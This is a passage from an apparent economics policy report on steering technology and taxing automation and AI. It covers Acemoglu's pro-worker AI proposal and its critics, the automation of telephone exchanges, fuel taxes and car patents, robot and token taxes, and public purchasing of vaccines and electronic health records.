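The estimates of how research responds to ageing, disease and fuel prices are fairly precise, but the estimates of harms and markups are rough. If only half of workers earn rents, the automation ratio rises to 0.91 and the loss shrinks to 0.2%. If the sample includes only rich countries, one version of the ratio falls to 0.34.

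The health markups come from the accounts of listed companies, many of which sell several kinds of product. Acemoglu also compared the years of healthy life that 71 treatments provided per dollar, which gave a ratio of about 0.6 and a welfare loss of 17–18%. This welfare loss is larger than the one based on markups, but the distortion of technology is smaller, because 0.6 is closer to the ideal of 1 than 0.43 is. Acemoglu mistakenly describes the distortion as even larger.

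The energy estimate uses a carbon cost of $26 a ton, which leaves out damage to other countries. Including worldwide damage raises the cost to $185 a ton, and the model then implies that almost no fossil-fuel research is worthwhile. The case for steering is strongest for energy, because economists agree that polluters don't pay for the harm they cause. It is much weaker for automation, where the estimated loss is the smallest of the three. However, the automation estimate leaves out inequality, which is one of the main reasons Acemoglu and colleagues worry about automation.

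### Is AI a better collaborator than replacement?

The proposal by Acemoglu and colleagues also depends on AI being good at collaboration. They argue that an automation tool has to be nearly flawless, while an adviser can be useful even if it is sometimes wrong, much as a stethoscope helps a doctor without making the diagnosis. They conclude that AI will more often work better as a collaborator than as a replacement.

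Programming shows that automation doesn't have to be flawless. AI writes most of the new code at Anthropic despite its mistakes, because tests catch many of them with little effort. Acemoglu and colleagues had expected AI to automate much of coding, but in other work, too, an employer compares a program with a worker who also makes mistakes, and cares about what the mistakes cost. Their argument is stronger for work such as customer service, where mistakes are harder to catch.

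Programmers still direct and review the code, but this collaboration is changing quickly as Claude leads more of Anthropic's research tasks. A worker who spends two years learning to supervise AI may find that much of the supervision is no longer needed.

Collaboration with AI can also reduce demand for workers, as with AI assistants in call centres, unless employers want more of the work done. Anthropic evidently wanted more software, but an airline with a fixed number of planes may not want much more maintenance.

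Robots are still clumsy, which protects the jobs of people who work with their hands more than it protects their pay. The imaginary Automator needs human hands but no human expertise. If AI improves at diagnosis faster than robots improve at using tools, airlines will find it easier to replace a mechanic's knowledge than the mechanic's hands. Acemoglu and colleagues suspect that pro-worker AI has the most potential in jobs that don't require a degree, but in many of those jobs, workers' expertise could lose its value in the same way.

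So the premise is reasonable where mistakes are expensive and hard to detect, but it is a poor general rule and has become less convincing since February. Even where people add something, pairing them with AI may not work well. Acemoglu and colleagues cite studies in which some pairings did worse than one of the two alone, and they want more research on how to design better ones.

### Spreading skills or keeping them scarce

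The economist Joshua Gans sees a contradiction in the definition of pro-worker AI, which requires a technology both to expand workers' abilities and to make their expertise more valuable. Expertise is valuable partly because it is scarce, so a tool that gives more people an ability will tend to lower what that ability earns. Gans points out that universal education did the same when it took away the premium that literate people once earned, but nobody calls education bad for workers.

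A tool that lets more people do expert work can raise or lower workers' total pay, depending on how far experts' pay falls. Suppose 100 experts earn $80,000 each and 300 assistants earn $40,000 each. A new tool lets 100 of the assistants do expert work, and experts' pay falls to $65,000. The original experts lose $1.5 million in total and the promoted assistants gain $2.5 million, so workers as a group gain $1 million. If experts' pay falls to $55,000 instead, workers as a group lose $1 million, although customers pay less.

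Ride-hailing apps are a real example. Acemoglu and colleagues count about 289,000 American taxi drivers and chauffeurs in 2000 and 780,000 in 2018. Over that period, drivers' earnings fell from 67% of the national average to 55%. The paper doesn't classify ride-hailing as pro-worker, but it acknowledges that millions of people chose the work over their alternatives.

The definition isn't strictly contradictory, because demand for a skill can grow faster than the number of people who have it. The job title "data scientist" dates from 2008, and by 2024 the United States had 246,000 data scientists with median pay of $113,000. But Gans is right that the benefit to incumbents is fragile. Once enough mechanics have retrained for spacecraft, an improved version of Liftoff would bring them competitors and lower their pay. Acemoglu and colleagues foresee this and say it worries them less, which suggests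 they don't want to protect scarcity for its own sake. They also want to loosen licensing rules, which would help nurses take over some of doctors' work.

Gans also argues that a policy should correct something specific that the market fails to price, as a carbon tax does, and he finds no obvious link between the nine policies and any such failure. This criticism is fair for building expertise in government, which would be useful whatever the market failure. It is less fair for antitrust, which the paper ties to start-ups' dependence on a few large buyers, or for taxes, where the paper says the tax code favours equipment over workers. *Distorted Innovation* also comes closer to what Gans asks for, since it identifies an unpriced cost of automation and tries to measure it. However, none of the nine policies directly targets rents, the market failure with the best evidence.

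### Predicting what a technology will do

The Economic Innovation Group (EIG), a US policy research organisation, doubts that governments could steer AI well even if markets go wrong. EIG's *AI* recalls that Theodore Maiman called the laser "a solution seeking a problem" a few years after he built the first one. Lasers later went into barcode scanners, surgery and telecommunications.

To discourage "so-so" automation, officials would have to predict whether a tool will replace workers or help them, how much it will raise productivity, and whether other firms will hire more people as a result. They would also have to guess what later inventions might build on it. *The Mirage of “Pro-Worker AI” via Public Policy* (2026), from the American Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank, adds the example of cash machines, which people expected to eliminate bank tellers. Instead, the machines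 made branches cheaper to run, so banks opened more branches and moved tellers into customer service.

This is a strong argument against having officials approve or ban particular tools. It is weaker against correcting a general bias, because equal taxes on labour and software don't require anyone to predict which software will succeed. In *Distorted Innovation*, Acemoglu gives the same reason for concentrating on harms and markups. EIG accepts that public money helped create the internet and GPS, but argues that the officials who award research grants don't have to forecast the demand for labour.

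EIG also warns of regulatory capture, in which companies gain control of the rules meant to restrain them. The largest AI companies know far more about the technology than regulators do, and could shape the rules to keep smaller rivals out. The risk is greater when a goal is as vague as "pro-worker". Acemoglu and colleagues praise an AI assistant that gives cleaners instructions and checks their work, but not the app Amazon uses to manage its delivery drivers. They guess that the two are technically similar and say they differ in intention. Regulators can't easily check a company's intentions, and any company would claim good ones.

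### The telephone operators

EIG's main historical case is the automation of telephone exchanges. In 1920 telephone operating was one of the most common jobs for American women. Operators connected each call by plugging wires into a switchboard, until mechanical switches let callers dial for themselves. *Answering the Call of Automation* (Feigenbaum and Gross, 2024) traced what happened to the operators and to the young women who would otherwise have become operators.

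Inventors developed mechanical switching by the early 1890s, but AT&T, which dominated the industry, found that it cost more and performed worse than operators. As the network grew, manual switching became more expensive because each new subscriber had to be able to reach all the others. In a working-paper version of their study, Feigenbaum and Gross (2020) attributed AT&T's decision to automate to this complexity rather than to labour market conditions. The case therefore offers little support for the idea that scarce labour leads to automation. AT&T began adopting mechanical switches in 1919. They served 32% of its telephones by 1930 and 60% by 1940, but didn't reach the whole network until 1978.

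Within a smaller city, however, the change usually happened all at once. After two or three years of preparation, workers cut the wires to the old switchboard and the new system took over within minutes. Feigenbaum and Gross compared 261 cities that switched by 1940 with more than 2,500 that hadn't. They traced about 27,000 operators from one census to the next, using family trees from the genealogy website FamilySearch to follow women who changed their names when they married.

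Existing operators fared worse in cities that switched. Ten years later, they were about 8 percentage points less likely to be operators than those in other cities, which reduced the share who stayed by about a third. Operators who had been over 25 were about 7 points less likely to have a job. Among those still working, they were about 10 points more likely to have moved to a lower-paying occupation.

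Younger women did better. The number of young operators fell by 50–80% after a switch to dialling, but the overall employment rate of young white American-born women, the group AT&T mostly hired, didn't measurably change. More of them became typists and secretaries or worked in restaurants. Most of the growth in secretarial work came from local industries that hadn't employed secretaries before, which Feigenbaum and Gross interpret as new work. Dialling can't have created these jobs by making businesses much more productive, because it saved less than an hour and a half a year per business telephone, and telephone charges typically rose.

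The evidence on younger women is less certain than the evidence on operators. The estimated change in their employment rate is close to zero, but the margin of error runs from a fall of about 0.8 percentage points to a rise of 0.9. The lost operator jobs amounted to 0.66 points, so the study can't quite rule out that none were replaced. It also can't rule out a 10% change in wages. In cities that the Great Depression hit hardest, employment did fall.

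EIG concludes that the government was right not to stop the switches, and that policy should help displaced workers instead of steering technology. The losses of older operators support the second conclusion, since new secretarial jobs for 18-year-olds did little for them. But the case also supports Acemoglu and colleagues' view that new tasks, more than productivity gains, keep people in work. No one had to plan those tasks, though a policy might have created them sooner.

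The precedent is only partly reassuring about AI. AT&T took nearly sixty years to automate one task, while AI can reach many cities at once over the internet. Young women could also move into office work that machines weren't yet taking over, but AI is automating office work too.

### Good for workers or good for society

Acemoglu and colleagues note that "pro-worker" and "socially desirable" don't always mean the same thing. The difference matters most where a technology makes something useful much cheaper. Suppose an AI tool lets nurses handle a million visits a year that used to require a doctor, and the price of a visit falls from $100 to $70. Patients save $30 million. If doctors lose $20 million in income and nurses gain $5 million, society gains $15 million overall even though these workers together lose $15 million. A licensing rule that kept nurses from doing the work would protect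 the value of doctors' expertise at the patients' expense.

Patients are often workers too, and a government might reasonably care more about a nurse's wages than about a wealthy patient's savings. In that case, it could share the gains through the tax system instead of giving up the cheaper care.

Household chores are an even clearer example. A robot that could do all of a family's laundry would create few new tasks for people and might reduce demand for paid cleaners, so it would fail the pro-worker test. But it would give millions of people, mostly women, several free hours a week.

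## Taxes: car innovation, robot taxes and the taxation of AI

A government can use taxes to change what inventors work on without judging individual inventions. The best evidence for this comes from cars, because governments have taxed petrol and diesel for decades at very different rates.

### Fuel prices and car patents

In *Carbon Taxes, Path Dependency, and Directed Technical Change*, Aghion, Dechezleprêtre and colleagues (2016) studied 3,412 patent holders, mostly companies, between 1986 and 2005. They counted patents for electric, hybrid and hydrogen vehicles as clean, and patents for internal combustion engines as dirty. To leave out minor inventions, they used only inventions that a firm had patented in the United States, Europe and Japan. Between 1978 and 2005 there were 6,419 clean patents of this kind and 18,652 dirty ones.

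Carmakers sell in different countries, so a rise in one country's fuel tax affects some firms more than others. The researchers used this difference to calculate a separate fuel price for each firm. If a firm had filed 20 of its earlier patents in the United States and 10 in Germany, American fuel prices got two-thirds of the weight and German prices one-third, before an adjustment for the size of the two economies.

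When a firm's fuel price was 10% higher, it filed about 10% more clean patents the next year and 6% fewer dirty ones. Among the dirty patents, those for engines that burn less fuel rose by about 3%, while the rest fell by about 8%. Expensive fuel makes an efficient engine more valuable but also shrinks the market for petrol cars, which may be why patents for efficient engines rose less than clean ones.

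Firms also tended to keep working on what they knew. A firm with 10% more past dirty patents filed 5.6% more new dirty patents, but only 1.4% more clean ones. A firm with 10% more past clean patents filed about 3% more new clean ones. Research by other firms also affected what a firm patented, if it took place in the countries where the firm's inventors worked.

This path dependence can help or hinder a tax. In a simulation by Aghion and colleagues that began in 2005, clean knowledge overtook dirty knowledge only well after 2030 if fuel prices stayed the same. A permanent 40% price increase worldwide brought the date forward to 2020. The same increase had a much smaller effect when the simulation left out the influence of past patents, because firms then couldn't build on the clean inventions that the higher price had encouraged.

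A formula from Hémous and Olsen shows why delay is costly. Suppose that the elasticity of substitution between clean and dirty goods is 3, that labour and machines matter equally in making them, and that both kinds of research are equally hard. The formula then simplifies to

profit from clean research ÷ profit from dirty research = (1 + research subsidy) × (1 + carbon tax)³ × (clean technology ÷ dirty technology)

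If clean technology is half as advanced as dirty technology, researchers switch to it once the carbon tax exceeds 26%, or once the government subsidises clean research by 100%. If the government waits until clean technology is only a quarter as advanced, the tax has to exceed 59%.

The car evidence has weaknesses. A 10% increase in fuel taxes, rather than fuel prices, was associated with only 4% more clean patents and 2% fewer dirty ones, partly because tax is only part of what drivers pay at the pump. When Aghion and colleagues used fuel taxes instead of prices, or started the data in 1991, they found no clear increase in clean patents with two alternative statistical methods, though they still found a fall in dirty ones. Government spending on clean transport research had no measurable effect.

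*Environmental Preferences and Technological Choices*, a later study by Aghion, Bénabou and colleagues (2023), suggests that greener attitudes among customers, together with more competition, can increase clean invention by carmakers as much as a major rise in fuel prices can.

### How the United States taxes workers and machines

The tax system already changes the prices that matter for automation, those of workers and machines. Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo (2020), in *Does the US Tax Code Favor Automation?*, estimated that American taxes took about 25.5% of what an employer spent on a worker. Most of this was payroll tax, at 15.3% of pay, and income tax, at about 10%. The figure rises to 33.5% if it includes the public benefits people lose when they take a job.

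Taxes on equipment and software were much lower. They took about 20% of the return on these investments in 2000, 10% in the 2010s and 5% after a tax reform in 2017. About half of the fall up to the 2010s came from rules that let companies deduct the cost of a machine from their taxable profits sooner. At a 21% corporate tax rate, a company that buys a $100 machine and deducts the whole cost at once saves $21 in tax. If it has to deduct $20 a year for five years, it saves the same $21 in total, but at 5% interest those savings are worth only about $19 today.

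These estimates predate the current law. The 2017 reform allowed companies to deduct the full cost of equipment immediately only through 2022, and the immediate share shrank each year after that. From 2022, it also made companies spread deductions for research, including software development, over at least five years. The One Big Beautiful Bill Act of July 2025 made the full, immediate deduction for equipment permanent and let companies immediately deduct the cost of research done in the United States. The 5% estimate assumed full deductions, so it probably fits current law better than the 10% estimate.

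Companies can deduct wages immediately. Once they can also deduct the cost of machines immediately, the corporate tax favours neither, and most of the remaining gap between taxes on labour and taxes on machines comes from workers' payroll and income taxes. A government can therefore close the gap by cutting taxes on labour or raising taxes on machines. ITIF (2020), a US think tank, disputes the comparison between the two tax rates and argues that higher taxes on machinery would significantly slow wage growth.

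### How taxes can change a firm's choice

Suppose a task costs a firm $95 if a worker does it and $100 if a machine does. The table shows each cost under different taxes, using illustrative rates.

| Taxes | Worker | Machine | Firm chooses |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $95 | $100 | Worker |
| 25% on the worker, 5% on the machine | $118.75 | $105 | Machine |
| 25% on both | $118.75 | $125 | Worker |
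| 25% on the worker and on the machine's return only | $118.75 | $106.25 | Machine |

In the second row, taxes lead the firm to buy the machine, even though the machine uses $5 more of the economy's resources. The firm would pay up to $113 before tax for a machine. If the machine cost $60, the firm would buy it in every row, so taxes would make no difference. Taxes affect only the close decisions, which are also the ones that produce "so-so" automation.

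The last row is closer to how taxes on machines work. Income taxes fall on the return from a machine, not on the part of its cost that covers wear and tear. Acemoglu and colleagues assume that equipment loses about 14% of its value a year and earns its owners a little over 4%, so the return is roughly a quarter of the yearly cost. A 25% tax on that quarter adds only $6.25, and the firm still prefers the machine. But the machine's price includes the wages of the people who built it, and those wages have already been taxed. Comparing 25% with 5% is therefore only a rough guide to how strongly taxes push a firm towards machines.

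The tax on wages encourages employers to automate a clerk's work, but it discourages households from automating their own chores. Suppose a rented NEO robot costs $16 for each hour of housework it saves. Someone who earns $20 an hour could work one more hour, pay for the robot and have $4 left over. After a 25% tax, they would keep only $15, which doesn't cover the robot, so they are better off doing the housework themselves.

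### South Korea's "robot tax"

The South Korean policy often called the first robot tax was a subsidy cut. It reduced a tax credit that let companies subtract part of the cost of automation equipment from their tax bills. *Don't tax the robot* (2025), an opinion piece in The Korea Times, says that in 2017 the government cut the credit from 3% to 1% for large companies and from 5% to 3% for mid-sized ones, and left it at 7% for small ones. ITIF (2026) says the credit for large companies fell from 7% to 3%. The Korea Times figure is more likely to be right, since *Robotization and Labor Market Dynamics in South Korea* (2021) also describes a cut of two percentage points.

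The change took effect in 2018. Holtmann, Braun and colleagues found in *Investment effects of a quasi-robot tax* that investment in automation then fell sharply in industries where the cut affected many firms. ITIF estimates that robot installations fell 28% compared with the same industries in Japan. Only firms that had no trouble raising money hired more people instead, and the average effect on employment was too small to distinguish from zero.

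A fall of 28% is surprisingly large, because losing two points of the credit raised the cost of a robot by only about 2% for a big company. Some companies may have hurried to buy robots before the credit shrank, which would make the following years look worse. Something else may also have hurt Korean industries more than Japanese ones. But the direction of the effect is plausible, and evidence from Japan supports it. *Robots on Sale* (Adachi, Kawaguchi and Saito, 2024) found that firms eligible for a tax credit on equipment adopted more robots.

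Both studies examine firms' purchases of robots, not the invention of new ones. Robot makers sell worldwide, so a small change in one country's taxes shouldn't alter their research plans much. In the car study, by contrast, the fuel price used for each carmaker reflected taxes in all its main markets.

### When economists favour taxing robots or AI

Tax economists usually start from a result Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees published in 1971. A government that can set its other taxes well should tax what people earn and spend, and let firms choose the cheapest way to produce things. A special tax on robots makes the economy produce less than it could.

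Acemoglu and colleagues accept this for a government that taxes labour and capital at the right rates. They estimate that the right US rates are about 18% for labour and 27% for capital, whereas the United States actually taxes labour more than capital. Moving to these rates would increase employment by 4%, but would improve wellbeing only as much as a 0.38% rise in consumption would.

The recommended tax on capital is high partly because the model assumes that people would save only a little less if their returns fell. Studies of wealth taxes in Denmark, the Netherlands and elsewhere support this assumption. Many older models instead assume that savings respond without limit, which implies that the government shouldn't tax capital at all in the long run. The model also assumes that a job is worth about 15% more to workers than the alternative, so too few people have jobs even before taxes.

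If the government can't change its general taxes, the model's results support a separate automation tax of about 10%, applied only to machines that do tasks people are relatively good at. The tax would raise employment by 1.14% and wellbeing by 0.09%, and slightly reduce output. In the worked example above, it would raise the machine's price from $105 to about $116, which is still less than the worker costs. Tax officials would need to distinguish these machines from ones that help people.

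Tax Foundation's *Increasing the Tax Burden on Automation Hurts Workers* objects that this research ignores the useful things workers can do after machines take over their old tasks. That isn't quite fair, because displaced workers in the model can move to the tasks that remain. But everyone in the model has the same skills, so it can't show who gains and who loses.

Another argument for taxing robots concerns inequality. A government can see what people earn but not what they could earn, so it taxes earnings. If it taxes high earners heavily, some of them will work less. A robot tax that narrows the gap in wages before tax can reduce the need for such high income taxes. The recommended rates are usually small. Arnaud Costinot and Iván Werning, for example, put the best rate at 1% to 3.7% of a robot's value. They also found that the best rate may fall as automation spreads, even while inequality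 increases.

For AI, the same reasoning can support a subsidy. In *Workers' Incentives and the Optimal Taxation of AI*, Growiec, Prettner and Szkróbka (2026) model an economy with cognitive and manual workers. They assume that ordinary machines raise cognitive workers' pay relative to manual workers' pay, and that AI lowers it. As long as cognitive workers earn more, the government wants to redistribute money to manual workers, but if it redistributes too much, cognitive workers will work less and earn only as much as manual workers do. AI narrows the pay gap, which makes cognitive workers less tempted to do this, so the best policy in the model is to subsidise AI and tax ordinary machines.

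The recommendation reverses if AI pushes cognitive workers' pay low enough that they would rather have manual jobs. AI then widens the gap instead of narrowing it, and the government should tax AI. Growiec and colleagues think this could happen soon, though office workers in most professions still earn more than cleaners. Their model shows whether to tax or subsidise AI but not by how much. It leaves out unemployment and the difficulty of finding a new job, which are the main reasons many people want to tax AI.

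In *The Economic Benefits and Costs of AI*, Jackson and Kanik (2026) would leave AI itself untaxed as long as its makers compete with each other. In their model, AI raises the wages of the people who build it and lowers the wages of those it competes with. The government can tax the first group to compensate the second without slowing the use of AI. To keep the second group as well off as before, the tax has to rise at first, but it can fall later as AI makes the economy richer. If a single company controls AI, taxing its profits can fund all of the compensation only once those profits have grown.

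This conclusion assumes that people work the same hours whatever the tax. In Acemoglu and colleagues' model, people work less when taxes on work rise, which is one reason the model supports lower taxes on labour. The evidence suggests that people do respond to some extent, so taxing the winners would probably do more economic harm than Jackson and Kanik's model implies. It could still do less harm than discouraging everyone from using AI.

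### Taxing tokens and other uses of AI

American politicians have begun to make specific proposals, and *Taxing Artificial Intelligence* (Faivre and Cen, 2026) describes several of them. Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed a one-time tax on large AI companies, based on their stock, to start a public wealth fund. Senator Mark Kelly wants technology companies to contribute to a fund for workers and infrastructure, and Senator Elizabeth Warren has called for an AI tax that takes account of data centres' energy use. Virginia's lawmakers have approved what seems to be the first US tax tied directly to data centres' electricity use.

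A one-time tax on stock raises money without making the next use of AI more expensive, as long as companies believe the government won't repeat it. A tax on electricity gives companies a reason to save power, and utilities already measure how much they use. But the amount of tax a company owes would have little to do with whether its AI replaces workers, since a data centre may use as much power to generate videos as to replace accountants.

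A token tax would apply more directly to the use of AI. Tokens are the small pieces of text, often a word or part of one, that language models process. AI companies commonly charge by the token, and Irwin, Wu and Barez (2026), in *Position*, propose adding a percentage to this charge. At a rate of 10%, the AI company would pay the government 10 cents for every $1 of tokens a customer buys. Countries without their own AI companies could collect the tax too, because it would depend on where the customer is.

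However, the proposal covers only final consumption and exempts AI sold between businesses. This follows the principle that governments shouldn't tax firms' inputs, but it means a bank could replace its clerks with AI and pay no token tax, while a student who used a chatbot for homework would pay. The tax might replace some of the revenue that governments lose when fewer people work, but it would do little to correct a bias towards automation in offices, which is one of the reasons Irwin and colleagues give for taxing AI.

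A tax on business use would address that problem but would be easier to avoid. Companies could run freely available models on their own computers, where there is no sale to tax. An AI company could also report fewer tokens than it used, or switch to a cheaper model without telling anyone. Many models produce reasoning that the customer never sees, which makes the token count hard to check from outside. Irwin and colleagues want the cloud companies that run the models to verify token counts, with standard estimates and full inspections as a backup. They acknowledge that nobody has solved the problem of checking these counts without access to the model.

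Governments could instead tax computation, which may be easier to audit. Irwin and colleagues object that if a model becomes twice as efficient, it can replace the same amount of work with half the computation, halving the tax. But their own token tax is a percentage of the price, so its revenue will fall in the same way if competition makes AI companies pass on their savings to customers.

Companies might also relocate. Taxing tokens in the customer's country would remove much of the reason to move data centres abroad, but a multinational would still have a reason to buy its AI through a foreign subsidiary. The United States has threatened tariffs against countries that taxed its digital companies. Such threats are a particular difficulty for small countries, and would be less effective against a group of countries acting together.

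Even a tax that nobody avoided might not change which tasks firms automate. If AI answers customers' calls for $6.50 an hour and a human agent costs $10, a 10% tax raises the cost of AI to $7.15, so the employer still chooses AI. Falling prices also weaken the tax. The cost per task fell by 40% between Claude Opus 5 and Opus 5.5, and it would still have fallen by 34% if a 10% tax had been introduced between the two. A tax high enough to offset such price cuts would be a heavy burden on everyone else who uses AI.

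The uses of AI that a modest tax stops may not be the harmful ones. For example, suppose one program replaces clerks and another helps nurses notice dangerous drug combinations. Each uses $100 of AI and is worth $105 to its buyer. A 10% tax raises the cost of each to $110, so neither buyer goes ahead. A third program, which replaces far more clerks and is worth $300, still sells. Losing the first program may not matter much, but losing the second could be serious if patients benefit in ways the hospital isn't paid for.

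Faivre and Cen suggest that a government could exempt AI that assists workers, but that would bring back the problem of telling helpful tools from harmful ones. Cutting payroll taxes would make workers cheaper relative to machines without the government having to define AI. Payroll taxes also fund pensions and health care, though, so the government would have to replace that money.

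## Public purchasing: vaccines and electronic health records

A tax changes the price of something people already buy, but it does little for people who need an invention they can't afford. A government or charity can help them by promising to buy the invention once someone makes it work. Economists call this pull funding, because the money goes to whoever delivers the result. Research grants are push funding, which pays for the work before anyone knows whether it will succeed.

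### What a promise does for the developer

Suppose a vaccine costs $400 million to develop and has an even chance of success. If it works, the company also needs a $200 million factory, which can make 500 million doses at $1 each. Once the factory exists, health ministries in poor countries can offer $1.50 a dose, and the company will accept because the alternative is an idle factory. The doses then bring in $250 million more than they cost to make, so the company's expected profit is

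50% × ($250 million − $200 million) − $400 million = −$375 million

and it never starts. If donors promise in advance to pay $3.50 a dose, the expected profit becomes

50% × ($1,250 million − $200 million) − $400 million = $125 million

If the vaccine fails, the donors pay nothing.

Economists call it hold-up when buyers force the price down after a company has spent its money. Kremer, Levin and Snyder (2020), in *Advance Market Commitments*, explain that hold-up discourages companies from building large factories as well as from doing research. A promise to buy a vaccine mainly has to pay for research if the vaccine is years away, and for enough factory capacity if it is nearly ready.

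A promise to buy can also help when buyers have money but are scattered. A public buyer can place one order for millions of people, so they don't have to recruit one another as the families who tried to share laundries did. Vaccines also have an externality, since a vaccinated child is less likely to infect the neighbours, who don't pay any of the price.

### The pneumococcal vaccine

In 2007 the World Health Organization estimated that pneumococcus, a bacterium that causes pneumonia, killed more than 700,000 children under five in developing countries each year. That year five governments and the Gates Foundation pledged $1.5 billion to an advance market commitment, a promise to subsidise purchases of a vaccine that meets set standards. Gavi, an international alliance that buys vaccines for low-income countries, launched the scheme in 2009.

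A manufacturer that joined had to supply an agreed number of doses a year for ten years, at no more than $3.50 each. In return, it got a share of the $1.5 billion equal to its promised annual doses divided by 200 million. In Gavi's example, a company that offers 50 million doses a year receives $375 million, paid as an extra $3.50 on about a fifth of its doses, which brings the average price over ten years to $4.25 a dose.

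The link to promised supply was important because, with a plain bonus of $3.50 per dose, a company with no competitors would eventually collect the whole fund however small its factory was. Collecting it would take about two years at 200 million doses a year and 14 years at 30 million.

Gavi's *Advance Market Commitment for Pneumococcal Vaccines Annual Report* for 2019 shows how the scheme grew:

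| Year | Doses bought | Countries using the vaccine | Children covered in the 73 eligible countries |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2010 | 7 million | 1 | 1% |
| 2012 | 58 million | 24 | 9% |
| 2014 | 100 million | 46 | 28% |
| 2016 | 164 million | 57 | 43% |
| 2018 | 149 million | 59 | 48% |

Gavi and the countries bought about 1.02 billion doses between 2010 and 2019. The $1.5 billion commitment covered only a small part of the cost. In 2019 Gavi sent $448 million to UNICEF, which buys the vaccine on its behalf. Only $74 million of that came from the commitment, and the rest came from Gavi's general funds.

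### Invention or supply?

Gavi estimated that the vaccine had reached more than 225 million children and would have prevented over 700,000 deaths by the end of 2020. The evidence is poor that the scheme met one of its aims, to speed up the development of new vaccines, although a Gavi director said when it was about to close that it had "now achieved everything it set out to do" (Gavi (2020)).

The medical charity Médecins Sans Frontières (MSF) points out that a pneumococcal vaccine had been on sale since 2000, but poor countries went without it because of its price. MSF's *Analysis and Critique of the Advance Market Commitment (AMC)* (2020) adds that other manufacturers had begun work on their own vaccines before the commitment existed. Gavi's chief executive, Seth Berkley, responded to such criticism by saying that the old vaccine lacked the strains most common in developing countries, and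 he credited the commitment with helping to produce two vaccines that included them. An MSF official called this "simply not true" in Development Today.

MSF seems to be right. Kremer and colleagues, who helped design the scheme, write that vaccines against those strains were already in late-stage trials when the donors made their pledge. Gavi's own final evaluation found no evidence that the scheme accelerated research on new products, though it did encourage multi-dose vials, which cut costs. A third vaccine, from the Serum Institute of India, qualified only in December 2019, and its developers had also received a lot of push funding.

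There is a better case that the scheme increased supply. Kremer and colleagues compare the pneumococcal vaccine with the rotavirus vaccine, which Gavi bought over a similar period without such a commitment. Pneumococcal vaccine coverage in Gavi's countries caught up with the world average almost five years sooner than rotavirus coverage did. If it had grown at the slower rotavirus pace, 67 million fewer infants would have received the pneumococcal vaccine.

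A comparison with one other vaccine is weak evidence, and pneumococcal disease may have been a higher priority for health ministries anyway. An earlier evaluation, Gavi's *Pneumococcal AMC outcomes and impact evaluation*, found that coverage was three to four times that of two other vaccines at the same stage, but attributed this partly to a strong World Health Organization recommendation and other Gavi programmes. Still, the vaccine cost only about $83 for each year of healthy life it saved, so even a small chance that the commitment brought it forward would justify the money.

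MSF also reports shortages of up to 29 million doses between 2012 and 2014, which delayed the vaccine in 23 countries. It blames initial forecasts that were too low and manufacturers that built only enough capacity to meet their contracts. Gavi's evaluation instead describes the forecasts as "structurally optimistic". Both could be true of different years, but either way the companies supplied the amounts they had agreed to rather than what countries turned out to need.

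### Did the donors pay too much?

By the end of 2019, Pfizer and GSK had been allocated $1.238 billion, or 82% of the fund. MSF regards most of this as a subsidy that the two companies didn't need, and says the designers lacked both cost data and experts who could have negotiated a lower price. The Serum Institute later offered its vaccine at $2 a dose.

Kremer and colleagues answer that a price that is too low does more harm than one that is too high, because companies may refuse to take part and children then go without a vaccine. By their calculation, $3.50 was a better offer than $2 if the lower price carried even a 4% risk of refusal. The risk would have to be much higher to justify $3.50 if donors would have spent the savings on something as cost-effective as this vaccine. Kremer and colleagues concede that at least one company would probably have accepted less, since both kept selling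 when the price fell to $2.90. A price difference of 50 cents per dose comes to $500 million over a billion doses.

Lobbying can affect which product a government promises to buy as well as what it pays. Companies with a nearly finished product have the most to gain from a commitment to buy, and politicians want results while they are still in office, so both tend to favour products that need little invention. Companies will also press for technical requirements that exclude their rivals. Kremer and colleagues suggest letting several groups design commitments for different products and compete for the money.

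Larger promises to buy may do more for invention. In 2020 the US government agreed to pay Pfizer about $2 billion for 100 million doses of a COVID-19 vaccine that didn't yet exist, and its vaccine orders from all companies came to around $29 billion. The first vaccine was ready by December. But rich countries were desperate for a vaccine anyway, and its development drew on decades of public research, so it's hard to say how much the orders contributed.

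### Electronic health records

With the HITECH Act of 2009, by contrast, the US government used public money to spread a technology that already existed. It paid hospitals to adopt electronic health records and later penalised those that didn't. In less than a decade, the share of hospitals with electronic records rose from about 10% to nearly all, as Acemoglu and colleagues note in arguing for the use of public money to steer AI.

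Some hospitals would have bought the systems anyway. In *HITECH Act Drove Large Gains in Hospital Electronic Health Record Adoption* (2017), Julia Adler-Milstein and Ashish Jha compared hospitals eligible for the payments with ineligible ones, such as psychiatric and rehabilitation hospitals. Among eligible hospitals, adoption grew by 3.2 percentage points a year before the payments began and 14.2 points a year afterwards. Among ineligible hospitals, the yearly increase went from 0.1 to 3.3 points. The difference suggests that the payments added about 8 points a year, or some 40 points over five years, roughly half of the total rise. The effect could be smaller if psychiatric hospitals were slower to computerise for other reasons.

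Doctors benefited less from the systems than these figures might suggest. Christine Sinsky and colleagues observed 57 American doctors for *Allocation of Physician Time in Ambulatory Practice* (2016) and found that they spent nearly two hours on electronic records and desk work for every hour with patients. The study didn't compare this with the time spent on paper records, so it doesn't show how much of the burden was new. But the government wasn't paying hospitals to save doctors' time, and the companies that sold the systems had little reason to prioritize it.

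The systems were also bad at sharing data. *Progress in Interoperability* (2017), by A Jay Holmgren, Vaishali Patel and Adler-Milstein, found that in 2015 fewer than 30% of hospitals could electronically find, send and receive patients' records and add outside records to their own. To qualify for the first payments, a hospital had to test only once whether its system could exchange data, and the test counted even if it failed. Hospitals and software companies also had commercial reasons not to go further, because sharing data makes it easier for patients to change hospitals and for hospitals to change software.

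The vaccine commitment paid for doses that met a medical standard, and it got a great many doses but not much new research. HITECH paid for hospitals to install and use software, and they did. In both cases the buyer mostly got what the contract measured and had much less success with goals that didn't affect payment. E-Rate, a federal subsidy for internet connections, was a similar programme for schools. By 2021, 95% of public-school classrooms had wifi, but that figure doesn't measure whether pupils learned more.

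### What public buyers pay AI companies for

American governments could have a lot of influence over AI in health care and teaching. Public insurance paid $2.1 trillion of the country's $4.9 trillion health bill in 2023, and public money covers about 92% of spending on schools. The effect on AI depends on what triggers a payment:

| What triggers payment | Example in 2026 | Easy way for the seller or hospital to earn more |
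|---|---|---|
| Patients reach health targets | Medicare's ACCESS programme | Enrol people who would improve anyway |
| Medicare avoids paying a claim | Medicare's WISeR programme | Refuse more requests |
| A doctor uses the software | Separate fees for AI services | Use it on more patients |
| A patient receives ordinary care | Standard fees | Use fewer hours of staff time |

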